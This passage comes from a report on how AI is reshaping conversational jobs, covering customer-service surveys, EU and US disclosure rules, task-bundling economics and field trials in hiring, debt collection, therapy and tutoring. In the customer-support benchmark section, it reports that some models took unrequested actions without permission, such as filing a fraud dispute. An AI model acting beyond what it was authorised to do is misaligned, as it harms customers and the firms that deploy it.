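Surveys usually find more resistance than experiments do. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI, asking about 45 tasks that an AI agent might do for them. Respondents were most willing to hand over communication and travel, and least willing to hand over mental health, physical health and professional work. Many were happy for the AI to do most of a task as long as a person kept the final say. However, that person was often the respondent, and wanting to approve your own travel booking is different from wanting a travel agent. People who had already used AI for a task were keener to automate it, which may be because they had got used to it or because they already liked the idea.

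Customer-service surveys need more caution, because companies that sell AI pay for some of them. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI Agent* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a survey by Parloa, which makes AI agents for customer service. Only 13.6% of its 1,001 US respondents trusted AI with complex requests, and 30.4% had no trust in it. Yet 85% said they would be very or somewhat likely to accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. Parloa benefits if firms believe that bad chatbots drive customers away and good ones don't, which is what the survey found. Even so, the most common complaint was that the bot didn't understand the customer, which a better bot would fix.

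People's stated preferences can also differ from what they like. Festor and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Osborne and Bailey in which people said they would prefer relationship advice from a person, then rated ChatGPT's advice higher when they didn't know the source.

### Rules that require disclosure or a person

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious, by the first interaction at the latest. A sales chatbot in the EU therefore can't wait until the end of a call to disclose that it is an AI. Some firms had hoped for a postponement, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that only providers of generative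 systems already on the market got extra time, until 2 December 2026, and only for the separate duty to mark AI-generated content.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not require anyone to offer a human alternative. It protects jobs only where customers hang up or go elsewhere when they learn they are dealing with an AI, as many did in a 2019 study.

Some American rules go further. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, though licensed therapists there may still use AI for administrative work and, with the client's consent, for some supporting tasks. Nevada passed a similar restriction two months earlier. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in 2025, would make firms tell callers when they are talking to an AI and transfer them to a person in the United States on request. The bill would keep some agents employed, but how many would depend on how often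 callers ask. The Illinois law protects the therapist's role even when clients would prefer a chatbot or can't afford a therapist.

Utah has taken nearly the opposite approach. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a report by Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), describes a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October. Nolla Health's AI system can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check only a weekly sample.

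The pilot keeps a doctor responsible at every stage but steadily reduces the doctor's work. This weakens the argument that accountability will protect jobs, since a doctor can answer for mistakes without seeing most of the patients. Acne is an easy starting point, because a poor choice from a short list of creams rarely does lasting harm. Utah already lets another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions, where mistakes can do more harm.

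## The case that conversational jobs will be divided up, not replaced

In Utah's acne pilot, software writes the routine prescriptions and a doctor checks a shrinking sample of them. Many economists and managers expect most conversational work to be divided the same way, with machines taking the routine exchanges, people keeping the hard ones, and employers redesigning each job around those. An interviewee in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, counts password resets, balance checks and appointments as "the easy stuff" that contact centres can already give to AI.

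### The argument for regrouping tasks

Brynjolfsson and colleagues made this argument in 2018 from their scores for machine-learning suitability, which vary much more between tasks than between occupations (standard deviations of 0.31 and 0.11). Squaring the two figures gives a rough idea of how much of the variation lies between occupations:

0.11² / 0.31² ≈ 0.13

So about seven eighths of it lies inside occupations. Nearly every job had some suitable tasks, and few if any had only suitable ones.

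They concluded that firms would have to regroup tasks to benefit from the technology. Suppose a housing office has ten advisers, who each spend half the day on routine questions about forms and half on tenants facing eviction. Software could answer the routine questions almost for free. But if every adviser's contract fixes that split, the office still gets only five advisers' worth of eviction work. If it gives the questions to the software and rewrites the contracts so that advisers work only on evictions, it gets ten advisers' worth. This helps the advisers only if enough tenants need help with evictions. If the office was already seeing all of them, it now needs only five advisers.

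More recent data support the claim that jobs are mixed. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2025) extracted 2.7 million tasks from UK Civil Service job advertisements and had eight AI models estimate how much of each task AI could do. Differences between tasks in the same role accounted for 65.3% of the variation in these estimates, while profession and grade together explained only 4.0%.

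Whether a mix of tasks protects a job is less clear. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) found that firms' demand for an occupation falls as its tasks become more exposed to AI on average, but falls less when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, because workers can move their effort to the others. Ledingham and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Civil Service recruitment. In the second year after ChatGPT's release, advertisements fell by about 10% for each standard deviation of average exposure. Roles with a wider mix of tasks seemed to do somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

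### Which jobs come apart

Splitting a job takes extra time, because someone has to pass the work on. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models a firm that organises three tasks. If hand-offs take no time, the cheapest design gives each task to a different worker. If they do take time, it is cheaper to keep the first two tasks in one job. AI can even make jobs broader. When it lowers the skill a task needs, the firm wastes less by having one person do several tasks.

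*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) distinguishes jobs by how hard they are to split. In a weak bundle, which is easy to split, AI takes some tasks and the human job narrows. In a strong bundle, AI makes the worker better at the job, but she stays involved in all of it. In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano compares accountants with bookkeeping clerks. Official US forecasters expect the number of accountants to grow by 5% by 2034 and the number of clerks to fall by 6%. A clerk records transactions, while an accountant also applies tax law to a particular client and carries the legal risk when she signs an audit.

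Garicano's first reason why tasks stay bundled in one job is unpredictable demand, which applies to conversation. A firm can send easy calls to a machine and hard ones to a person only if it can tell them apart, and often nobody can until the call is under way. The clinic caller's request to move an appointment seemed routine until she mentioned chest pain.

Having the machine handle customers first and pass on those it can't help solves part of this problem, but those customers may be less patient by the time they reach a person. Harvard's D3, a research institute, describes a study in which customers whose chatbot had failed suspected that a human agent who replied quickly was still the bot. Slower replies helped to rebuild their trust.

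Some early evidence of regrouping comes from freelance work. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, studied job postings on the platform Upwork. Postings that involved AI asked for slightly more tasks than others and combined tasks that clients had seldom requested together before. Their fixed budgets were about 52% higher than those of other postings in the same category and month. But much of this work is technical or creative, such as adding AI to an app or producing videos, so it is weak evidence of how a bank will organise its phone line.

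### Why the remaining work is harder to measure and reward

Machine learning works best on tasks with measurable results, which are also the ones on which an employer can most easily judge a worker. Brynjolfsson and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that if machines take over these tasks, workers keep the ones with the noisiest results.

Suppose a support agent handles 67 contacts a day, most of them simple, and resolves 82%. Her daily rate will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of:

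√(0.82 × 0.18 / 67) ≈ 0.05

Suppose the standard deviation of a customer service agent's daily resolution rate is about 5 percentage points. If she then gets only hard contacts, handles 40 a day and resolves 60%, the standard deviation rises to about 8 points, although she is no less consistent than before. If her bonus depends on her resolution rate, more of her pay depends on luck. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe this as moving risk from the firm to its workers, who may need extra pay for bearing it.

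This could matter a lot in customer service. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), a study of support agents, reports managers' estimates that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's take-home pay. An employer could switch to a flat wage, but that would weaken the incentive to do well. If the employer instead rewarded whatever is still easy to count, such as speed, agents would have a reason to hurry a bereaved caller off the phone.

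Targets set before AI was introduced can also make good workers look bad. ICMI, a trade body for contact centres, warns that average call times may rise because AI is filtering out the simple calls. It also warns of burnout when agents take one difficult call after another.

Pay will probably change unevenly. Freund and Mann's *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (2025) finds that a shift in a job's tasks can have large effects on earnings that differ from worker to worker. If AI took over password resets, a support agent who was fast at them but bad at calming people down could earn less, while a colleague who was good with upset customers could earn more.

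### Assistance for support agents

The best field evidence on dividing work this way comes from trials in which AI assists a person who still holds the conversation. These trials show whether workers do better with AI, but they can't show how many workers a firm will keep.

In the customer support study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 5,172 chat agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for a large US software firm. An assistant built on GPT-3, an early language model, suggested replies and links to technical documents, which agents could ignore. The firm introduced it gradually, mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, partly because the trainers could run only a few sessions a week. This let the researchers compare changes in output between agents who had received the assistant and agents who hadn't yet. Managers chose who went first, so the evidence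 is weaker than a randomised trial would provide, but a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour. Novices and less skilled agents gained about 30%, while the most experienced gained little and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience. Before the assistant was introduced, customers asked to speak to a manager in about 6% of chats, and that share then fell by almost a quarter. This matters for the division of labour because these requests move hard cases to more senior staff, and with AI's help junior agents could keep more of those cases.

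The results also suggest that AI is useful for more than easy cases. Chats about the most common topics, such as payroll and account access, became about 10% shorter, while those about moderately rare topics became about 14% shorter. Most agents already knew how to reset a password, so the AI helped them more with problems they had rarely seen.

### The Alibaba experiment

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba that is closer to the arrangement supporters of this view expect. Alibaba's customers reach a human agent only after a chatbot has tried to help, so the agents already handle the problems it could not solve. In 2024, the company gave 2,895 of 5,940 agents an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution for each chat. All the agents had been in the job for less than a year, and the trial lasted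 four weeks.

Agents with access to the assistant identified the customer's problem 7.9% faster and finished chats 1.1% faster. Their average rating rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. These gains are small partly because agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the assistant in every chat would shorten chats by 4.1% and raise ratings by 0.18 points, at least for agents who use it when offered.

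Access to the assistant made no measurable difference to repeat contacts. Both before and during the trial, customers came back about the same problem within three days after 38% of chats. Ni and colleagues' explanation is that Alibaba did not change what its agents could offer. A customer who wanted a refund that the rules didn't allow was still refused, though more quickly and perhaps more pleasantly. So some contacts are hard because the agent lacks the authority to solve the problem, which better conversation doesn't change.

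The lowest-rated fifth of agents gained most, with their ratings rising 0.81 points. Ratings for the top fifth fell 0.28 points, and their customers came back slightly more often. When the best agents used the assistant, they spent more time away in other chats and replied more slowly in the later stages. Some of this difference could be chance, since agents with unusually low ratings one month tend to do better the next, with or without the assistant. Ni and colleagues say they compared top agents with and without the assistant, which should address this problem.

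### When 60% automation saves a third of the work

Even if a machine closes every easy contact, the saving in human work is smaller than the number of contacts suggests. Suppose a contact centre gets 1,000 contacts, of which 600 are easy and take 4 minutes each, and 400 are hard and take 12 minutes each. Without a machine, the staff need:

600 × 4 + 400 × 12 = 7,200 minutes

| What the machine does | Contacts left for people | Minutes of human work | Fall in human work |
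|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 7,200 | none |
| Closes every easy contact | 400 | 4,800 | 33% |
| Closes every easy contact, but hard ones take 2 minutes longer after the hand-off | 400 | 5,600 | 22% |
| Closes every easy contact and half of the hard ones | 200 | 2,400 | 67% |

In the second row, the firm has automated 60% of contacts, but human work has fallen by only a third. A manager who cut staff by 60% would leave 2,880 minutes of labour for 4,800 minutes of work.

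Losing a third of the jobs is still a large loss. Contacts would have to grow by half, to 1,500, with the same share of hard ones, to restore the original 7,200 minutes of staff work. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond point out that some customers may now avoid calling because of long waits and poor service, so better service could lead more of them to call. But a machine that answers at once will probably attract mostly easy questions. If all the growth is in easy contacts, the machine will handle it and the staff will get no extra work.

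Assistance would cut the hours further. The same researchers estimate that with it, the software firm they studied could handle the same number of issues in 12% fewer worker-hours. If that saving also applied to the 400 hard contacts, the staff would need about 4,200 minutes, and contacts would have to grow by about 70% to make up the difference.

### Where novices would learn

Dividing the work this way could leave new agents without the training they need for harder calls. They learn the company's products and how customers behave from simple calls, where mistakes do little harm. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models this problem for work in general. In the model, novices do routine tasks alongside an expert and pick up knowledge that the expert could not write down. If machines do the routine tasks, firms hire fewer novices, and less of that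 knowledge is passed on.

Supporters of the divided job can answer that workers also learn from AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond looked at chats during software failures, when the assistant gave no suggestions. Agents who had used it for a few months were still faster than before they had it, and the gain was mainly among those who had followed its advice closely. But these novices were still getting the full range of cases, including easy ones, so the result doesn't show that someone can start with only the hard ones.

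A firm could also keep some easy contacts for trainees. In the example, giving them 100 of the 600 would add 400 minutes, or about 8%, to the human work. A firm could afford this, but it has little reason to pay for it if its trained agents may soon leave.

The junior job may also disappear while the senior one survives. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows how protecting a bundle of tasks can preserve the top job and eliminate the less expert job that used to include the automated part. When Ledingham and colleagues had a language model redesign 80 Civil Service teams with a smaller headcount, it cut junior and middle-ranking posts and gave the remaining staff more AI output to check. No department carried out these plans, so they are weak evidence of what managers will do, but managers may well ask a language model for this kind of advice.

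### Transcripts and the moving line

Agents who keep the hard cases also produce data that could train a machine to handle them. The company that built the software firm's assistant trained it on past chats and gave extra weight to those by top performers. Those agents gained little from the assistant, and the researchers had no individual pay data to show whether the firm rewarded them for their examples. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond suggest that firms may need to reward people for contributing to training. They also see a risk that if the best agents start to settle for adequate suggestions, the firm will have fewer original solutions for training the next version.

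Machines should learn hard cases more slowly, because these cases are rarer and their results are harder to judge. But this is only a delay, and current language models need far fewer examples of each kind of case than the 2020 assistant did. If a machine also learns to close half of the hard contacts in the example, human work falls by two thirds, and contacts would have to triple to restore it.

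Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast automatic telephone switching, which took over operators' work and sharply cut demand for them, with a tool that automates one narrow task and leaves workers time for the rest. A technology that starts by automating one task can later take over the rest of the job. Garicano accepts a version of this worry about his own theory. According to Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), he regards unbundling as the real threat to workers, because if coordination becomes cheap, "only shells of jobs remain" and many more people can do them.

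He replies that some work stays with people for reasons other than difficulty. Customers and colleagues may share private information only with someone they trust, and someone has to be liable when things go wrong. These reasons apply much better to an accountant who signs an audit, or a social worker whom a family trusts, than to a support agent. An agent's hard cases are often hard because she lacks the authority to approve a refund, and an employer could give that authority to the software instead.

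## What happened in trials where an AI system held the conversation

Even if an employer lets software approve refunds, the software still has to handle the customer's call. The four views about interpersonal work first disagree over whether a machine can carry a whole work conversation and achieve the result the job exists to produce. Exposure scores only estimate whether it can. Trials in hiring, debt collection, therapy and teaching have tested this with real applicants, borrowers, patients and pupils, while researchers in customer support mostly use simulated callers.

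The choice of comparison matters as much as the AI's performance. A therapy chatbot that does better than a waiting list has only done better than no treatment, which is a weaker result than an AI interviewer doing as well as a professional recruiter.

### Job interviews

Telephone surveys are among the most scripted work conversations, because the interviewer reads out fixed questions and records the answers. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) describes a voice agent that did this with members of the public, who learned at the start that they were talking to an AI and could end the call. They were unusually willing, since all had answered a survey for the same polling company before and none had opted out of automated ones.

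A job interview is less predictable because the interviewer has to follow up on what the applicant says. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested an AI interviewer at PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The trial randomly assigned eligible applicants to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent called Anna, or a choice between the two. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, reports that the trial randomised 67,056 applications and assigned 53,660 of them directly to a human or the AI.

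Anna disclosed at the start that it was an AI. It followed the same guide as the recruiters, asking about eligibility, career goals, experience and education, then describing the job and taking questions. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test and decided whether to make an offer.

Recruiters offered jobs to 8.70% of applicants after a human interview and 9.73% after an AI interview, a rise of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. These figures count everyone in each group, including people who never got an offer. Among those who accepted an offer, the AI group was only 6% more likely to start, so roughly two thirds of the rise in job starts came from the extra offers.

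About 60% of the recruiters had predicted that AI-led interviews would be of lower quality, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* The transcripts suggest that the AI's advantage was consistency more than charm. It covered more topics on average, and 42% of its interviews met the researchers' standard for a comprehensive interview, compared with 39% of the recruiters' interviews. In the 2026 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel argue that when many recruiters conduct the same interview, differences between recruiters get mixed up with differences between applicants, and that the AI reduces this noise.

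Another possible explanation for the extra offers is that recruiters were more lenient towards applicants they had not spoken to. They judged human-led interviews only when they had conducted them themselves, and they gave higher scores to applicants whom the AI had interviewed, mostly because fewer got low scores and more got medium ones. But lenient hiring should have produced worse staff, and the AI group's hires stayed slightly longer, with no decline in productivity. So the interviews probably did contain better information, although one month is a short time in which to judge a hire, and the trial doesn't show that a machine could make the hiring decision as well.

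About 5% of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant was unwilling to talk to an AI, and 7% ran into technical problems. Applicants found the conversation less natural than one with a human recruiter, but they were about as willing to recommend the firm to a friend. Of the applicants the AI interviewed, 3.30% reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those a recruiter interviewed.

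Of the applicants who had a choice, 78% chose the AI. Applicants choose an interviewer partly for how well they expect to come across, so this is weaker evidence than it looks against the view that people will insist on a person. Those who chose the AI had lower test scores. Jabarian and the economist Pëllumb Reshidi have modelled the consequences, and Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises their work. In their model, firms that treat the choice as a signal of ability hire better, and weaker applicants do worse than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random.

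This evidence all comes from one firm, one country and one kind of job. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended. He thinks voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured roles best.

### Debt collection

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses records of more than 22 million cases to study calls to late borrowers at a large Chinese online lender. Unlike job applicants, who want the conversation to succeed, late borrowers usually want it to end. Both the AI and human callers gave the amount owed, answered simple questions, warned of the consequences of not paying and tried to get a promise to pay.

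Choi and colleagues ran two comparisons. The first uses the lender's rule that AI callers permanently kept debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less of principal remaining, while larger debts passed to human callers by the sixth day. Borrowers who owe 299 yuan are much like those who owe 301, so the difference in repayment around that line is a fair estimate of the effect of passing a debt to a human caller. They measured repayment as the money collected, discounted for delay, as a share of the overdue payment. The AI was 9 percentage points behind after a month and still about 5 points behind after a year. The gap was larger among borrowers with low credit scores, who probably needed persuasion more than a reminder.

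The second comparison is a randomised experiment on larger debts, and it answers the question of whether a later human call makes up the difference. Half of the borrowers heard from people from the start. The other half heard from the AI on days 2 to 5 and from people after that. For every 1,000 yuan overdue, the shortfall in the AI-first group was:

| Days overdue | Shortfall (yuan) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 120 |
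| 10 | 20 |
| 30 | 8 |

Human collectors recovered most of the shortfall within days of taking over from the AI. But the last 8 yuan hardly shrank over the next 11 months of human contact, and the same borrowers were 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 payments. When an inexperienced human collector made the first call, by contrast, the shortfall disappeared within a few days.

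Part of the gap arose because human callers rang more often in the early days. Choi and colleagues therefore looked only at the first call that each borrower answered. The AI's calls were 31 seconds shorter on average, and the share of borrowers who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower. Borrowers who promised the AI they would pay were also less likely to do so than those who promised a human. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel little moral duty to a machine, so breaking a promise to one bothers them less.

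The main weakness of this evidence is that the technology is old. The lender's AI sorted each thing the borrower said into one of seven categories and replied accordingly. If the borrower shouted or complained about the calls, it read out a closing message. Its voice was recognisably synthetic. A current language model would handle shouting much better, so the part of the gap that comes from short, rigid calls should shrink. The part that comes from borrowers breaking their promises may not, because it depends on whether a person or an AI is asking rather than on the caller's skill.

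Language models may also have the opposite fault. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) tested them in simulated negotiations and found that they conceded too much compared with human negotiators. The lender's system never let a borrower delay past the end of the day, but a language model might agree to a delay that the lender can't afford. The researchers improved the models' decisions by adding separate planning and judging steps, so this fault looks easier to fix than the problem with promises.

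After subtracting callers' salaries, Choi and colleagues found that the lender's AI was as cost-effective as human callers on small debts and less cost-effective on larger ones. Their calculation leaves out the cost of recruiting and managing callers, which would favour the AI if included, and the cost of developing the software, which would count against it.

In Luo and colleagues' 2019 experiment, an undisclosed chatbot matched proficient workers at sales calls, but it was offering an attractive loan renewal, as Choi and colleagues point out. Xu and colleagues' chatbot was offering truck drivers work. The late borrowers, by contrast, had to pay and got nothing new in return. Machines may therefore be much closer to people at selling a good offer than at getting somebody to do something unpleasant.

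### Customer support

Much of the evidence on customer support comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The best known is τ-bench (tau-bench), which Yao and colleagues published in 2024. In its tasks, a language model plays a customer with a goal, such as moving to an earlier flight. The AI agent has to find out what the customer wants, follow the company's policy and make the change in a database. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes τ-bench as well suited to exposing typical failures of service work, such as giving wrong information, breaking a policy or misunderstanding the request.

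Later versions added phone support, voice and banking. *Jarvis* (2026), a study of a newer voice agent, counts a task as solved only if the database ends up in the right state and the agent has taken the required actions. An agent gets no credit for being kind and patient if it cancels the wrong flight.

The headline number is usually the share of tasks that an agent solves on one attempt. τ-bench also introduced Pass^k, which *DuplexWorld* (2026) defines as the probability that all *k* runs of a task succeed. If an agent has a chance *p* of solving a particular task on any one run, then:

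Pass^k = average of p^k over all tasks

Suppose that two agents each solve 80% of tasks on one attempt. The first has an 80% chance on every task, so its Pass^4 is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The second always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest, so its Pass^4 is 80%. Although their single-attempt scores are equal, a firm would much prefer the second agent, because it could give that agent the calls it always handles and keep people for the others. The first agent could fail on any type of call, so all of its calls would need checking.

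*τ-knowledge* (2026), from Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, shows how large the difference can be in practice. Its tasks are set at a bank with 698 policy and product documents, and a task requires information from about 19 of them on average. In one task, a customer disputes a transaction and also wants a higher credit limit. The policies on disputes and credit limits interact, so the agent has to handle the requests in the right order. It later has to refuse a claim that contradicts the rules.

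| Best model | Solved on one attempt | Solved on all four attempts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, March 2026 | 25.5% | 9.3% | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 37.4% | 20.6% | 0.55 |

The last column follows *SEATauBench* (2026) in dividing the repeated score by the single score. A ratio of 1 would mean that the agent solves the same tasks every time.

GPT-5.5 solved about 20% of the tasks in all four attempts. If it had the same 37.4% chance on every task, it would have done so on only about 2%, so it does some tasks dependably. But nearly half of its successes (16.8 of the 37.4 points) came on tasks that it also failed at least once in four tries. A manager who saw it succeed once on one of those tasks would have been wrong to stop checking. The single-attempt score of 37.4% is a fair estimate of the share of calls that will go right, but it overstates the share of call types that the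 firm can leave unchecked.

Finding the right document is only part of the difficulty, since the best score was still only about 40% when Sierra gave the agents the relevant documents in March. Some models did what the customer asked and then did something extra without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute alongside a replacement card. On the older airline, retail and phone-support tasks, leading models routinely score above 80% on one attempt. Developers have released stronger models since May, so the bank scores no longer show what the best systems can do, but the gap between succeeding once and succeeding four times will probably remain.

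Agents also do worse when the customer has to do some of the work. *DuplexWorld* cites a fall of 18 to 25 percentage points in the phone-support tasks when agents had to guide the user through the steps instead of acting alone.

Speech adds to the difficulty. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, ran 278 of these tasks as phone calls. GPT-5 solved 85% of the tasks in text. Voice agents solved 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% with background noise and varied accents. In May, Barres (2026), one of the benchmark's creators, reported that voice agents had closed most of the gap with text models that do not reason step by step before answering.

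The benchmarks also have faults. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, reports that τ-bench still contains tasks that are impossible to solve or have no single right answer, and that its method of combining scores overstates some models' performance. Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline*, a public leaderboard, removed one agent's results because the agent's instructions contained examples from the test. The callers are simulated, and a score is hard to interpret without a matching one for human agents, who also fail, as the repeat contacts at Alibaba showed.

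Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, argue that these tests neglect things a company cares about, such as whether the agent admits liability or promises too much. They built a benchmark from ByteDance's service records, including a set of conversations chosen to provoke such mistakes. GPT-5.2 made them in 40.6% of those conversations and the ByteDance team's specially trained model in 8.7%. The specialised model was no better at avoiding false or unsupported statements, which it made in 19.7% of the conversations designed to test for them, against 16.5% for GPT-5.2.

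Gao and colleagues also tested a new model on real users in community support and livestreaming, splitting them at random between it and the model already in service. The new model resolved 23.67% more issues and sent 6.6% fewer users to a person. This is good evidence that support systems are improving with real customers and that the improvement reduces the work reaching human staff. But the trial compared two AI systems, so it doesn't show how either one compares with a human agent.

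### Therapy and medical consultations

Therapy is harder to judge than a refund request because its result is a change in how somebody feels over months. The trial that drew the most attention tested Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College. C4TBH's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* reports that researchers used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned them to Therabot or a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms improved significantly and that users trusted the chatbot about as much as they would a professional.

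No group in the Therabot trial saw a therapist, so the trial can't establish that the chatbot works as well as one. People who answer an advertisement for a therapy app are also likely to be comfortable with using one. The Mental Elf, a site that appraises mental-health research, lists being able to use Therabot at any time among the possible reasons for its success. A therapist sees a client for perhaps an hour a week and isn't available in the middle of the night, so the chatbot has this advantage even if its conversation is worse.

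In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli university students to 12 weeks with an AI platform, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. Students who used the AI ended with anxiety scores 2.17 points lower than the therapy group's, on a scale from 0 to 21. They also did better on depression than the waiting-list group and had better well-being than either group. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ.

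The AI system outperformed group therapy on anxiety, but by almost exactly the same margin as it outperformed the waiting list (2.15 points), so group therapy did no better for anxiety than waiting. Either the therapy was unusually weak or it did not suit these students, so the AI system's lead over it proves less than it seems to. The trial also provides no evidence about individual therapy, where one person has a therapist's attention for the whole session.

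Researchers in Stockholm compared AI with individual therapists more directly, although on a narrower task. In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) divided 263 adults into six groups to test a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy, which trains people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Four groups took the course and got weekly written feedback on their homework from either an AI model or one of 13 therapists. Half of these participants were told the truth about who wrote the feedback and half were not. Of the other two groups, one took the course without feedback and the other was put on a waiting list.

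In Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026), scores on a social anxiety questionnaire fell from about 40 to about 28 with AI feedback and to about 26 with a therapist's. Neither the actual nor the supposed author of the feedback made a measurable difference to symptoms or to how close participants felt to the writer. About three quarters of participants had expected to do better with a person. Some who received AI feedback wrote back that nobody had ever understood them so well and that the therapist had chosen the right profession.

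Each of the six groups had only about 44 people, too few to rule out a real two-point advantage for therapists, so the researchers plan a larger trial. The course, which they based on a self-help book, may also account for much of the effect. A licensed psychologist read every AI message before it went out and never had to change anything, but this means the trial did not test an AI system working unsupervised.

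Pooled results are less encouraging. They usually come as effect sizes, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. A negative number means fewer symptoms with the chatbot. Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, summarises a review of 20 randomised trials of generative systems. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (2026) covers chatbots that deliver one kind of therapy, and *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (2026) covers university students.

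| Trials in the review | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI systems, all comparisons | −0.21 | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Chatbots for cognitive behavioural therapy | −0.40 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| University students, against little or no treatment | −0.41 | −0.44 |

An effect of −0.21 means that the typical person who used the chatbot had fewer symptoms afterward than about 58% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect. Even this result is uncertain, because it is not statistically significant under a stricter method. Of the 20 trials behind it, 14 had a high risk of bias and only two had a low risk. Few followed people for more than three months.

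The review of university students also found two comparisons between a chatbot and another conversational program, which showed no reliable advantage for depression or anxiety. So chatbots look better than nothing, at least for depression, but it is much less clear that they are better than something simpler. They may lack the ability to adjust. PsyPost's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* describes research in which chatbots could run a basic session but struggled to adapt it to the individual. This is close to Deming's argument that learning who a particular person is remains the hard part.

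A doctor taking a patient's history, like a job interviewer, has to ask the right questions and use the answers to reach a judgment, in this case a diagnosis that somebody can check. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues compared AMIE, a Google system, with 20 primary care doctors across 159 cases. Actors played the patients and typed their side of the conversation without knowing whether they had reached AMIE or a doctor. AMIE made more accurate diagnoses, and specialist doctors rated it higher on most measures of the consultation. But typing suits a language model, and most doctors are not used to seeing patients this way. The actors also had scripts to work from, while a real patient may forget an important symptom or be too embarrassed to mention it.

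### Lessons

Three 2026 trials of AI tutors had different results. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* reports that eight weeks of teacher-led use of the Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than pupils there typically gain in a year. That would move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. Stronger pupils gained most.

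In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the online lessons of Khan Academy, an education charity. Pupils with an AI tutor added to the lessons made small gains, about the same as pupils without one. They seldom used the tutor, so the trial shows little about how well it teaches pupils who do talk to it, and more about whether pupils will start a conversation with it when nobody insists.

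*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) found that access to a tutor at a US university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations when comparing sections of the same course, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. Only 30 instructors took part, so chance differences between them could explain part of the effect. The rest may be because students let the tutor do some of the thinking, but the grades alone can't confirm this.

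None of the three trials tested a machine that replaced a teacher, and the one clear success had a teacher in charge. A tutor's explanation can be correct, clear and welcome but leave the student unable to do the next problem alone. A tutor has to wait for an exam that the student takes without help to find out whether the teaching worked, whereas a support agent knows by the end of the call whether the customer's flight has been changed.

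### What the successes share

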